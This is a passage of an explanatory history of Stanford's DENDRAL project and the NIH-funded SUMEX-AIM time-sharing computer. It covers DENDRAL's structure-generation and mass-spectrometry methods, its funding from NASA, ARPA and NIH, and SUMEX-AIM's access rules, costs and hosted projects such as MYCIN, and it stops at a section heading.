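# DENDRAL and SUMEX-AIM as precedents for public AI research infrastructure

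## What was DENDRAL, and how did it work?

DENDRAL was a Stanford University research project to develop computer programs that could work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It began in 1965 and ran for more than fifteen years with US government funding from NASA, the Defense Department's research agency and the National Institutes of Health. From 1973 its programs ran on SUMEX-AIM, a computer at Stanford funded by the National Institutes of Health and shared by researchers across the country. DENDRAL and SUMEX-AIM are an early example of a government funding both AI research and the computer used for it.

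People usually call DENDRAL the first expert system, meaning a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge from human specialists, often as if-then rules. In their retrospective *DENDRAL*, project members Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) call that label debatable and note that the AI pioneer Allen Newell gave it to MYCIN, a later Stanford program for medicine. They are more confident that DENDRAL was the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning.

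### The people and the machines

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, came to Stanford in 1959 to found its genetics department. He also ran a laboratory for NASA that designed instruments, including a mass spectrometer, to look for life on Mars. He brought DENDRAL its problem and the algorithm at the centre of the solution. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had studied under Herbert Simon, arrived in January 1965 looking for a real scientific task in which to study how people get from data to hypotheses. Bruce Buchanan joined in 1966 with a philosopher's interest in scientific reasoning, and did much of the work of turning chemists' knowledge into rules.

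The chemists' know-how came from the laboratory of Carl Djerassi, who co-invented the contraceptive pill and co-wrote an influential book on mass spectrometry. Lederberg waited to approach him until there was something to show. Lindsay and colleagues recall that Djerassi immediately saw how stupid the program was, but also saw that it ran. He assigned people to help, including Alan Duffield, who worked with Buchanan almost daily.

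Lederberg recalls in *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* that when he learned to program in 1962, he handed in a deck of punched cards and usually waited about 12 hours for the result. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, was just becoming available. In 1966 the group got access to a time-sharing machine in Santa Monica. They connected to it from a teletype in Palo Alto over ordinary long-distance phone lines, and the phone bill was often $2,000 a month.

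### What a mass spectrometer measures

A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a small sample. Some molecules stay whole and become electrically charged, and many break into charged pieces. An electric field speeds these up, and a magnetic field sorts them by mass, bending the paths of light pieces more than those of heavy ones. The output, a mass spectrum, lists the fragments' masses and how abundant each one is.

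The chemist has to work out the molecule from its pieces, and no equation does that. Chemists can use physics to calculate how a known molecule will break, which takes a lot of computation, but nobody can invert the calculation. The DENDRAL group therefore treated the problem as a search. Their method, which they called plan-generate-test, was to derive constraints from the data, list every structure that meets them, and then rank the structures by how well they predict the data.

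### From a mass to a formula

The first useful number is the mass of the whole molecule. In round figures hydrogen weighs 1, carbon 12, nitrogen 14 and oxygen 16, so a molecule of mass m that contains only these elements has to satisfy

h + 12c + 14n + 16o = m

where the letters h, c, n and o count the atoms of each kind. This is the problem of making change: which coins add up to the sum? Valence, the number of bonds that each kind of atom can form, removes many of the answers. Fourteen hydrogens weigh 14, but no such molecule exists, because a hydrogen atom forms only one bond.

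For a mass of 46, three formulas containing carbon remain possible: CH2O2, C2H6O and CH6N2. But on the scale where carbon is exactly 12, the other atoms' masses are not quite whole numbers. Hydrogen weighs 1.0078, nitrogen 14.0031 and oxygen 15.9949. The three formulas therefore have masses of 46.0055, 46.0419 and 46.0531, respectively, and an instrument that measures mass to a few thousandths can distinguish C2H6O from the other two.

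For a molecular mass of 46, the possible formulas can be worked out by hand. For 718, Lederberg notes, hundreds of formulas fit the whole-number mass. The published lookup tables ran to 570 pages and stopped at about mass 500. Lederberg found that using remainders after division by 12 removed carbon from the calculation, and after several rounds of such tricks he needed only a one-page table and a few steps on a pocket calculator. He later saw this arithmetic as a preview of DENDRAL, because applying a little chemistry early had greatly reduced a blind search.

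### From a formula to every structure

A molecular formula doesn't specify which atoms are bonded to which. C2H6O, for example, can be ethanol (CH3–CH2–OH) or dimethyl ether (CH3–O–CH3). Structures with the same formula but different connections are called isomers. It is easy to see that a list of two isomers is complete, but C20H43N has 14,715,813 isomers.

Lederberg's dendritic algorithm, from which the project took its name, lists every way of joining a given set of atoms, without duplicates. Avoiding duplicates is the hard part, because the same molecule can be written in more than one way. CH3–CH2–OH and HO–CH2–CH3 are both ethanol, for example, but a simple program would count them separately. Lederberg treated a molecule without rings as a mathematical tree and gave each tree a single standard notation, called its canonical form. The program works outwards from the centre of the molecule,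 divides the remaining atoms among the branches in every permitted way, and outputs only canonical forms.

Structures containing rings were much harder to list, because a ring has no natural starting point and its symmetries produce duplicates. Harold Brown, Larry Hjelmeland and Larry Masinter eventually solved the general problem using group theory and proved that the list was complete and free of repeats. Completeness matters to a chemist because it means that any structure missing from the output was removed by an explicit constraint.

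Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, had objected to this kind of approach in 1961, arguing that searching through all possibilities is too inefficient for any nontrivial problem. Lederberg replied that Minsky was thinking of chess, which has 10^120 possible lines of play. A chemist's problem might have between a million and a trillion candidates, and a program can handle that many if it cuts off large branches of the search early.

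### Cutting the branches

DENDRAL narrows the possible structures using heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but may be fallible. Each heuristic links a pattern of peaks in the spectrum to a piece of a molecule. If the pattern is present, the program adds the piece to GOODLIST, and every structure it generates must contain that piece. It puts pieces that the data rule out on BADLIST. The generator treats each GOODLIST piece as one large atom, a "superatom", and that alone saves a great deal of work.

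Ketones, for example, have a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen inside the chain, and they tend to break right next to this group, on one side or the other. Either way, the charged piece keeps the carbon–oxygen group, which weighs 28. The masses of the two possible charged pieces therefore add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28, because both include the group. The ketone 3-hexanone weighs 100 and gives peaks at 57 and 71, which add up to 128. Its formula, C6H12O, allows 91 structures. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1970) reports that with the ketone rules switched on, the program generated only the correct one.

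### Predicting the spectrum

The program passes the surviving structures to its PREDICTOR, which builds a predicted spectrum for each one by applying rules about which bonds break, then applying them again to the resulting pieces. The program drops candidates whose predicted spectra conflict with the measured one and ranks the rest.

The method depends on good rules for how molecules break apart, as ethanol and dimethyl ether show. The group's crudest theory, the "zero-order theory", assumed that every bond breaks, one at a time. Ignoring bonds to hydrogen, it predicted fragments of mass 15, 17, 29 and 31 for ethanol, and 15 and 31 for dimethyl ether, so a peak at 29 should indicate ethanol. In practice both compounds produce that peak, because fragments of the ether break down further. The tallest peak distinguishes them. Ethanol breaks easily between its two carbons and leaves CH2OH, so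 its tallest peak is at 31. Dimethyl ether has no carbon–carbon bond and mostly loses a single hydrogen, so its tallest peak is at 45.

The zero-order theory worked acceptably for amino acids, the first family the group tried, though not always well. For leucine, the program generated 288 candidates and rejected 277 of them after prediction, but the right answer only tied for second place. The theory was no use for most other families.

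### Fourteen million candidates

Amines, which contain a nitrogen atom, were the group's hardest early test. Nitrogen forms three bonds, while the oxygen in ketones forms two, so for any given number of carbon atoms there are many more amines than ketones, and the methods that had worked for ketones failed. The group listed all 31 possible arrangements of atoms immediately around the nitrogen and wrote tests for each. They also let the program use data from a second instrument, the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which can show how many methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens each) a molecule has.

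Feigenbaum and colleagues tabulated the results for dozens of amines, of which these are five:

| Amine | Possible structures | Left after mass spectrum | Left after adding methyl count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-n-propylamine | 507 | 2 | 1 |
| Di-isopentylamine | 1,238 | 109 | 16 |
| Tri-n-pentylamine | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| Bis(2-ethylhexyl)amine | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

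Most of the dramatic narrowing in the bottom row came from the NMR data. The mass spectrum alone left well over a million candidates, too many to be useful. The methyl count then singled out the correct structure because this molecule is one long unbranched chain on a nitrogen, and only an unbranched chain has so few methyl groups. Branched compounds such as bis(2-ethylhexyl)amine stayed ambiguous.

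In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, Buchs, Delfino and colleagues ran the program on 91 amine spectra, and its output included the correct structure every time. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the spectra were not a fresh test. The researchers had added at least one rule to deal with small amines that caused trouble. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) says that the group generally revised the planning rules for a family of compounds until they worked on all the available spectra.

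### Rules in a table

At first the chemistry was written into the program's procedures, so changing an assumption about ketones meant rewriting code. Buchanan and colleagues describe sessions in which a chemist and a programmer sat at a teletype for an hour or two. The chemist explained a rule, the programmer half understood it and went off to code it, and at the next session the program produced peaks that no real spectrum had. Some errors came from misunderstandings, others from the chemical rules themselves. For instance, an early rule required both ketone peaks to be tall, but ketones with a methyl group on one side turned out not to obey it.

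To fix this, Buchanan moved the knowledge into tables of explicit rules, separate from the code that applied them. Each rule linked a piece of molecular structure to what happens to it in the instrument. The pair could then change an entry and rerun the program several times in a session. Lindsay and colleagues report that the final set had roughly 50 rules for reading spectra, across ten families of compounds. This separation of rules from code later became the standard design for expert systems.

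The chemists also benefited from the project. One of them listed 30 possible surroundings for the nitrogen in an amine and believed the list was complete until a program found the 31st. Djerassi later called parts of his book "woefully inadequate".

During these years Lederberg complained to Feigenbaum that DENDRAL was too specialised to teach anyone much about intelligence. Feigenbaum replied that this was the point: "Knowledge, not tricks or metaphysical insight, is what makes the program effective." The wording is Lederberg's paraphrase from memory. The idea became the project's main influence on the rest of AI, where most researchers were then looking for general methods of reasoning.

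The amine results support Feigenbaum. The group estimated that specialised rules solved such problems up to thirty thousand times faster than the program's general methods, and with those rules the amine program did not need the PREDICTOR. Still, the slogan understates the importance of the generator, a very clever piece of search. Lindsay and colleagues call the generator indispensable and concede that most fields have nothing like it, but they also count it as specialised knowledge. If the generator counts as knowledge, it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against the slogan. It is safer to say that once a complete generator existed, facts about particular families of molecules helped far more than better general-purpose search did.

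### CONGEN and Meta-DENDRAL

CONGEN, short for "constrained generation", was the part of DENDRAL that chemists found most useful. It handled molecules with rings, and it let chemists type in constraints from any source instead of relying on the program to infer them from a spectrum. In one demonstration, the user entered the formula C12H14O and nine further facts, including a five-membered ring with a carbon–oxygen double bond and no methyl groups. CONGEN returned 18 outline structures, which became 47 when it unpacked the superatoms, because each superatom could attach in more than one way. Chemists applied CONGEN to marine sterols, insect secretions and the body fluids of patients with suspected inherited metabolic disorders.

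The group also used the program to check about a dozen published papers. The program often found other structures that fit the published constraints. In all but one case, further data showed that the chemist's structure was correct. In the remaining case, the chemist agreed that he had missed a few possible structures.

Getting fragmentation rules from experts was slow, so Meta-DENDRAL inferred them from a set of molecules with known structures and their spectra. For each molecule, it worked out which bond breaks could explain which peaks. It then looked for features around the breaking bonds that recurred across the set, starting with very general descriptions and making them more specific as long as the evidence improved. Finally, it merged and trimmed the rules.

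In 1976 the group reported in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* that Meta-DENDRAL had rediscovered the known fragmentation rules for simple amines and estrogenic steroids. It had also found previously unpublished rules for three related families of steroids, the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes. These rules were new chemistry, but a modest advance, because people had chosen the families and supplied the vocabulary for the rules. Lederberg adds that the computers of the day limited the work, because testing each candidate rule meant running DENDRAL again.

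King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls the two programs the "founding masterwork" of machine discovery. But King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also design and carry out experiments and revise their hypotheses based on the results, and counts Adam, a yeast-genetics robot from King's own research, as the first. DENDRAL worked on data that people had already collected.

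### How good was it, and who used it?

The group's assessment of the program became more modest over time. In 1969 they gave a few spectra to the program, some graduate students and a postdoctoral fellow. On one problem the program found the answer, two students included it in shortlists of two and four candidates, and the postdoc missed it. On the last problem the program missed the answer, while the postdoc narrowed it to two candidates, one of them correct. The computer took two to five minutes a problem and the chemists fifteen to forty. A year later Feigenbaum and colleagues rated the program an expert on some families of molecules, even compared with the best humans, and "a novice, or worse" on most of chemistry. By 1993 Lindsay and colleagues claimed only that the full system had rivalled *non-expert* chemists on the classes of compounds for which it had the rules. Their estimate is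 probably the one to trust, since they had every reason to be generous.

Progress was slow because every family of compounds needed its own rules. Working out a set usually took weeks at the console with a chemist, and the approach might still prove unsound. The group had to discard its first scheme for ethers and start again. Lederberg recalled that each weekly meeting produced a dozen new ideas, each of which would take weeks to program before the group could see whether it worked. After more than a decade, DENDRAL could still analyse only certain groups of compounds, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*.

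Stanford eventually licensed the programs to a company that sold software to chemists, but few chemists adopted them. Lindsay and colleagues offer ten guesses as to why, including the cost, the time needed to learn the system, and some chemists' feeling that thinking was their job. Their most convincing explanation is that the program was useful only when it returned somewhere between a dozen and a hundred candidates. If it returned a handful, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and if it returned a thousand, the problem was still unsolved. Experts could often reduce the hardest problems by hand to something manageable, and for routine ones it was frequently enough to look the spectrum up in a library. By 1993 DENDRAL no longer ran as a single package, because nobody had cared enough to maintain it. Pieces of it survived in other people's software, such as the routines that drug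 companies used to search their collections for molecules with a given substructure.

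## Who paid for DENDRAL, and what did the money change?

DENDRAL's money came mainly from NASA, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which set out to pay for an expert system. NASA wanted instruments that could look for life on Mars, ARPA wanted computer science that might one day help military commanders, and NIH wanted better tools for medical research.

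### NASA and the problem

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Lederberg worried that military and propaganda competition would push science out of the space programme, and began to lobby for biology. In 1960 NASA asked him to set up his instrumentation laboratory at Stanford, with Elliott Levinthal as its technical director. Lederberg recalls that most of his colleagues did not expect a mission to test for life on Mars until well into the 21st century.

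Mass spectrometry suited the task because it is very sensitive and the user need not guess in advance which molecules will turn up. It also produces many numbers, so the laboratory began using a small computer to handle them. The laboratory first had to turn masses into formulas, then formulas into structures. Lederberg described his structure generator in a series of reports to NASA, the first in 1964, before Feigenbaum arrived at Stanford.

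NASA supplied DENDRAL's problem in the sense that its money gave a geneticist engineers to work with and a reason to care about mass spectrometry. The technique would have been at Stanford anyway, because Djerassi, who had joined the chemistry department in 1959, was already an accomplished mass spectrometrist.

NASA kept funding the laboratory as its work moved away from Mars. *Cytochemical Studies of Planetary Microorganisms*, Lederberg and Levinthal's report for 1964–65, listed mass spectrometry alongside gas chromatography and tests of a laboratory computer. Lederberg and Levinthal reported that a NASA grant was still the laboratory's main support in 1968–69. By 1971, the first item in their report was DENDRAL, including Meta-DENDRAL, though the title still referred to planetary microorganisms. DENDRAL was still a reasonable fit for NASA, which encouraged its researchers to find uses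 for their work on Earth.

The Air Force also paid for mass spectrometry in the same laboratory from 1965 to 1967. In *Molecular Biology Applications of Mass Spectrometry*, Lederberg and Levinthal told the Air Force that the aims of this work were closely related to those of the NASA programme.

### ARPA and the machines

ARPA set up a computing office in 1962 that funded AI researchers on easy terms for its first decade or so. J.C.R. Licklider, its first head, argued that AI was the key to better military command and control, a category broad enough to cover almost anything. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, the office raised Stanford's allocation in 1965, and the increase paid for better computers and five large AI projects. An April 1965 memo introducing DENDRAL to graduate students credits an ARPA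 contract, as does Sutherland's *Heuristic DENDRAL*, an account of the project's programs.

That memo, by Feigenbaum and his colleague Richard Watson, describes a chemist at a display screen judging structures the program proposed. The program would prompt the chemist for reasons and turn them into rules. Nobody could work that way on the campus computers. The computation centre ran three express batches a day on its IBM 7090 and usually returned a one-minute job within 90 minutes. Lederberg (1965) called this excellent service, which it probably was for statistics.

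The 7090 also had too little memory. The group wrote DENDRAL in LISP, a language that the AI researcher John McCarthy had designed for manipulating symbols. LISP stores data as branching lists, which match the branching structure of molecules, but the programs needed a lot of memory. Looking back, Lederberg was surprised that the group had managed so much on the computers it had.

ARPA's sponsorship got the group around both obstacles. In 1966 it gave them access by telephone to the Q-32, a time-sharing machine in Santa Monica. McCarthy, by then at Stanford, later acquired a PDP-6, an interactive computer on which the group could work much more comfortably. Sutherland reported a working program in February 1967. Buchanan and a chemist would change a rule and rerun the program several times in a session, which would have been hopeless with a wait of an hour or more between runs.

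Labour was the other bottleneck, and better machines did not remove it. Lederberg estimated that debugging and checking took 90% of the effort of getting an expert's knowledge into a program. Hardware more clearly held back the science in Meta-DENDRAL, which constantly reran DENDRAL.

### NIH and ACME

Lederberg and McCarthy had been talking since about 1962 about bringing time-sharing to Stanford. They found the money when they learned that NIH could fund "research resources", meaning facilities that many projects share, as well as individual studies. This allowed a medical school to have its own large computer.

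In September 1965 Lederberg applied for $2,763,407 over five years to fund the Advanced Computer for Medical Research, or ACME. He planned to rent an IBM 360/50 and connect it to twenty typewriter terminals, roughly one for each department. The application gave seven example uses, including pharmacology, neurology, anaesthesia and Feigenbaum's "mechanized induction", which was DENDRAL. NIH was buying a general medical computer that an AI project could also use.

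*Advanced Computer for Medical Research*, Lederberg's 1967 request for continued funding, gives 1 September 1966 as the start of ACME as an NIH project and December 1966 as the date the main equipment arrived. By mid-April 1967 the staff were offering "a very limited but true timesharing service". The National Library of Medicine says that Stanford installed ACME in 1965, but that was the year of the application. Lederberg's dates are preferable because he was writing at the time, to the agency funding the project.

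NIH's first award was equivalent to about $440,000 a year, against a request for about $522,000. The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a private charity, had already given $80,000 for planning, which let the staff design and simulate the system before the NIH grant began. In February 1967 Lederberg told colleagues that the two sources together provided about $500,000 a year, which was "not nearly enough" (Stanford University, *The ACME (Advanced Computer for Medical Research)*, 1967). The campus computation centre helped by buying back a fifth of the machine. Users paid $200 a month for each terminal and nothing more for time-sharing.

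The money paid for programmers as well as hardware. For 1967–68 Lederberg budgeted about $253,000 for renting equipment and $208,000 for staff. The programmers wrote their own time-sharing system for the medical school. The campus centre had ordered a larger machine, and IBM was so late with the software for it that the centre planned to use ACME's instead.

ACME's contribution to DENDRAL is harder to judge. The National Library of Medicine says that DENDRAL ran on it, and Lederberg credits it with giving more people access to the programs. But its designers built it for laboratory data and wrote its compiler for a version of PL/1, a general-purpose language, while DENDRAL was written in LISP. Lederberg also warned in 1967 that ACME would not be a "financial panacea" for anyone who "merely needs an immense number of machine cycles", a description that later more or less fit Meta-DENDRAL.

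NIH supported DENDRAL's chemistry through a separate grant. In a renewal application, *Resource Related Research*, Lederberg asked for $1,639,456 in direct costs for the three years from May 1974. Much of this kind of money paid for staff time. Lederberg's staff list had Buchanan working on the project full time, the chemist Alan Duffield half time, Feigenbaum for a fifth of his time and Lederberg for a tenth. Djerassi later asked for another $1,611,719 for 1980–85 in *Resource-Related Research*. These sums are requests, and NIH could give less, as it did in ACME's first award.

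The reports, memos and applications identify these grants and contracts:

| Funder | Grant or contract | What it supported | Dates in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | NsG 81-60 | Instrumentation laboratory | Report for 1964–65 |
| NASA | NGR-05-020-004 | The same laboratory, later including DENDRAL | Reports for 1968–69 and 1971 |
| ARPA | SD-183 | Feigenbaum's AI research | Credited in April 1965 |
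| Air Force | AF 49(638)-1599 | Mass spectrometry | July 1965 to December 1967 |
| NIH | FR 00311, later RR 00311 | ACME | From September 1966 |
| NIH | RR-00612 | DENDRAL's chemistry | Renewals sought from 1974 and 1980 |

### Did the funding climate favour useful AI?

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field in the United States, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. IBM was enthusiastic about AI early on, but around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for it. According to the National Research Council, ARPA, a federal agency, provided most of the country's AI funding from the 1960s to the 1990s. In *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, Skinner (2012) considers the freedom ARPA gave researchers the essential part of its contribution. At MIT, for example, an ARPA time-sharing project spent about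 a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

ARPA's funding terms tightened from 1969. Its computing office gave AI a separate budget line, which invited more scrutiny. In the same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" use in specific military functions. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's research council, and the Defense Department responded by setting up a panel to assess ARPA's AI programme. Funding moved from robotics to work with a defined mission.

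DENDRAL was an AI program with an obvious scientific use, but ARPA's later pressure for applied work cannot have caused Feigenbaum to choose chemistry. The project began in 1965, when ARPA was at its most relaxed, and he chose the field because he wanted a concrete case of scientific reasoning to study. The National Research Council nonetheless presents DENDRAL as an example of the gradual turn to applied work.

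It is reasonable to infer that DENDRAL's usefulness protected it in the 1970s, although none of these records shows an official choosing it over less practical AI for that reason. The National Research Council reports that ARPA's AI money for Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon did not "diminish much", but the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. DENDRAL had results to show, including papers in chemistry journals, and it could also apply to NIH, which would have been difficult for a robotics group. The evidence that usefulness mattered to funders is better for the 1980s, when ARPA announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme that named advanced expert systems among its goals.

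In December 1973, a second version of the NIH chemistry renewal, *Resource Related Research* (Djerassi, 1973), named Djerassi as head of the project in place of Lederberg and asked for five years' support instead of three. Lederberg had just become head of SUMEX-AIM (Rindfleisch, *SUMEX-AIM Resource*, 1973), which would be reason enough to hand over the chemistry grant, though the group may also have wanted a chemist as its public leader.

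### Was public money decisive?

Lederberg gave the funding agencies a lot of credit for the project's success. He looked back "in awe" at their forbearance and called their support a gamble, though he added that they often made the group work hard on its proposals. He also credited chance with bringing the right people and ideas together. Feigenbaum partly disagreed. He pointed out that he and Lederberg had met at a 1963 meeting on computer models of thought because both were interested in the subject. The only thing he called "lucky" was having gone to the college where Herbert Simon taught.

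Two of Lederberg's other reasons concern the university. Stanford put no rigid barriers between departments, and its hands-off approach "worked admirably, so long as we were able to secure funding". The senior professors risked their credibility but had secure jobs. He doubted that untenured colleagues would have felt safe enough to join, and some students worried that there would be few jobs combining AI and molecular biology.

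His explanation leaves out another advantage, which is documented in the ACME papers. In 1965 Lederberg chaired the committee that would set ACME's policy, and Feigenbaum sat on it while directing the campus computation centre. DENDRAL's leaders therefore had a large say in how the computers around them were run. A group with the same grants but weaker connections might have had a harder time.

The National Research Council goes further, calling the returns on public investment in AI "clearly enormous". But its agreement with the project's participants is weak confirmation, because it relied mainly on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, and for DENDRAL it refers readers to the project members' own retrospective. It also says the program rivalled *expert* chemists on some classes of molecules, which is more than Lindsay and colleagues claimed in 1993.

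The case for public money is strongest for computing. The campus 7090 could not hold the programs, IBM had lost interest in broad support for AI, and the Macy Foundation's planning grant was less than a fifth of what NIH then provided in a year. It is hard to see who else would have paid for years of interactive computing on a project that was not close to yielding a product.

Funding explains much less about why the work took the direction it did. ARPA supported MIT and Carnegie on similarly generous terms, but Skinner notes that Newell and Simon, at Carnegie, mostly studied small, closely defined problems such as games. Stanford had Lederberg, a geneticist with an algorithm, and chemists willing to spend years helping to put their expertise into a program. Lederberg thought that finding such people would be the greatest obstacle for anyone trying to repeat the experience, because they had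 to give up immediate progress in their own fields to build a system that might become useful much later.

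## How did SUMEX-AIM share one computer across a country?

SUMEX-AIM, short for Stanford University Medical Experimental Computer for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine, opened to users in the summer of 1974. Stanford had originally asked NIH in 1972 for a machine to succeed ACME, chiefly for DENDRAL and a few other medical school projects. The two negotiated for about eighteen months. According to Stanford University's *Research Plan*, the 1977 application to renew the grant, NIH decided that it could best justify a computer of this size if it specialised in one kind of work and served users across the country. Lederberg conceded that looking after Stanford's own needs would have been "far more convenient", but he thought that plan infeasible and too modest.

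Stanford University's *SUMEX-AIM Prospectus* (1974) set out to encourage applications of AI in medicine and to show that health researchers across the country could share a computer over a network. Sharing it this way would test management as much as technology. AI groups tended to work alone and make little use of each other's programs, and Lederberg hoped a common machine would change this.

### Who got in

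In *SUMEX-AIM Resource Management* (1973), Baker, an NIH official, proposed giving half the machine to Stanford's medical school and half to users elsewhere. The staff also needed time to maintain and improve the system, so in practice each group of users got 40% and the staff got 20%.

Approved users paid nothing for computer time. With no price to limit demand, a committee had to do it. Baker's plan set out these steps for a national applicant:

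1. The applicant sent in a short account of the problem and why it needed this machine.
2. An advisory group of AI researchers and physicians judged its scientific merit and its relevance to AI. They also estimated how much load it would add and whether the applicant needed training.
3. A smaller executive committee made the decision.
4. NIH told the applicant the result, and the SUMEX staff connected the successful ones.

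Baker himself served as secretary to both groups. For projects at the medical school, Lederberg decided with the help of a local committee.

Admitted projects received computer time and often the cost of their network connection, but no money for salaries. Each project had to win its own research grant. *The Seeds of Artificial Intelligence* (Freiherr, 1980), a booklet for NIH, lists the projects' funders, including the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, several parts of NIH and a drug-industry foundation. Wayne County, Michigan, paid for a project on speech aids for disabled people.

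The committees could turn away good medical research if it did not need AI or could run on an ordinary computer. They expected users to share their programs and expertise, and they did not want hospitals to depend on the machine for routine care. On the application form, applicants explained what time of day they would compute and how their project would eventually manage without SUMEX. Newcomers with promising but unfinished plans could start with pilot projects, and anyone with a good reason could try existing programs through a guest account.

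The people who decided on applications were not very independent of the applicants. In 1980 the seven members of the executive committee included Feigenbaum, who by then headed SUMEX; Saul Amarel and Jack Myers, who led projects on the machine; and Stanley Cohen, who had worked on one. The field was so small that a committee of complete outsiders might not have understood the applications. The larger advisory group included Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, neither of whom led a SUMEX project.

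### One machine, soon full

Stanford chose a PDP-10 from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) with a KI-10 processor. Its operating system, TENEX, ran large LISP programs well and was already popular with AI groups, so users could exchange software with them. The machine initially had less than a megabyte of main memory.

The 1977 application gives the approximate price of each upgrade and its effect on capacity at busy times, where 1.0 means one KI-10 working with no time lost to overhead:

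| Date | Addition | Price | Useful capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | Original machine | $800,000 | 0.6 |
| November 1974 | A third more memory | $75,000 | 0.85 |
| Spring 1976 | Second processor | $200,000 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Approved by 1977 | Twice as much memory | $100,000 | 1.7 (estimate) |

One line of the application dates the second processor to May 1975, but the usage records before and after its installation fit spring 1976.

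By autumn 1974, a few months after it opened, the machine was full at peak hours. Doctors could not easily work at night, so the staff moved some of Stanford's own computing to those hours. They also wrote software to divide the processor's time. Short interactive tasks, such as editing text, went first. Longer calculations competed for the remaining time, and in each 100-second cycle the system favoured projects that had not yet used their share. It did not reserve time for any project, so when one was idle the others could use its share.

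This made the crowding fairer but did not end it. After the second processor arrived, the machine delivered about 70% more computing time a month, but users soon filled that too. In the longer term, Stanford encouraged established projects to get their own computers. From 1977, Rutgers University also reserved part of the machine at its own NIH-funded computing centre for national users.

### Getting there by telephone

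Most distant users dialled a local number for Tymnet, a commercial network that carried their typing to Stanford. SUMEX paid the network charges and the user paid for the phone call. Typing over the connection could be frustrating, because TENEX often had to receive each character before it could determine what to print back. Users began to notice delays of about a fifth of a second, and at the worst times a character from New York took nearly three seconds to arrive. The staff measured the delays and pressed Tymnet for better routes, with some success.

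The ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network, was better for moving files between computers but was open to fewer people. SUMEX had agreed to allow access only for users with ties to ARPA's contractors and for software exchange with other TENEX sites. In 1975 the network's new managers announced that users must have a Defense Department affiliation.

SUMEX was not the only ARPANET node outside the Defense Department at the time, although Rindfleisch, who directed it for most of its life, later wrote that it was. Two of the first four nodes were at UCLA and the University of Utah, and NASA's Ames Research Center and the National Bureau of Standards, both civilian, had joined before SUMEX did. Rindfleisch may have meant that it was unusual for a medical agency to sponsor a computer on the network, which is more plausible.

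### What it cost

Baker's start-up budget of October 1973 paid for four full-time posts, including a director, at a rate of $128,280 a year before overheads. The full grant's budget for the first five years was $3,245,000, an average of $649,000 a year. Of that total, $1 million was for equipment.

In 1975 the staff had to work out a unit cost for Congress. They counted 11 projects and 88 active users, excluding themselves, which came to $59,000 a year per project and $7,375 per user. Some accounts served several people, so the true cost per person was probably lower. But the figures exclude the projects' own research grants, so they greatly understate the total cost of the work. The staff also objected that a head count could not measure the value of building a research community, which is a fair point, though they had an interest in making it.

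### MYCIN and the other programs

The AIM community, as the admitted groups called themselves, grew from 5 projects in 1973 to 11 in 1978. In 1980 Freiherr counted 16 full projects and 3 pilots. His directory has only 18 entries, but the Rutgers entry covers two programs.

MYCIN, from Stanford, became the best-known SUMEX-AIM project. It asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which bacteria were the likely cause and recommended drugs. Its knowledge consisted of about 500 if-then rules, an approach taken from DENDRAL. It could explain its advice by showing the rules it had used.

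Rindfleisch says MYCIN scored better than human prescribers. The main evidence is a test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten treatment plans for each. One came from MYCIN, five from Stanford infectious disease faculty, and one each from a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists judged the plans without knowing who had produced them.

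The specialists found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty members' plans and 30% for the student's. MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best faculty member by only 2 judgments out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists on ten cases of one disease. Nobody's plans scored very well because the specialists disagreed so much among themselves.

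MYCIN never entered routine use on patients. Its developers had planned to try it in Stanford's hospitals, but it covered only some infections, and a doctor had to sit at a terminal and answer its questions on a crowded time-sharing machine. ONCOCIN, a successor that advised on chemotherapy, did reach preliminary use in May 1981.

INTERNIST had a much broader target, all of internal medicine. Myers, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and the computer scientist Harry Pople wanted it to handle patients with several diseases at once. By the mid-1970s it covered roughly half of the major diseases in the field. Rindfleisch wrote only that it had partially achieved its objectives. PUFF had the far smaller task of interpreting lung function tests, using about 250 rules similar to MYCIN's. Stanford built it with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, and by 1985 it had moved at least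 partly to another computer. MOLGEN, also from Stanford, helped biologists plan experiments on DNA.

The clearest case for a shared machine is ACT, John Anderson's psychology project to model human memory and learning. Anderson moved from Michigan to Yale and then to Carnegie Mellon. Stanford University's *Annual Report-Year 12* (1985) reports that the program stayed where it was and the project did not lose a day's work. INTERNIST also supports the case, because the Pittsburgh group developed it without a suitable computer of its own. The case is weaker for MYCIN and MOLGEN, whose developers were at Stanford and would have needed only a local machine.

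### Tools, a handbook and electronic mail

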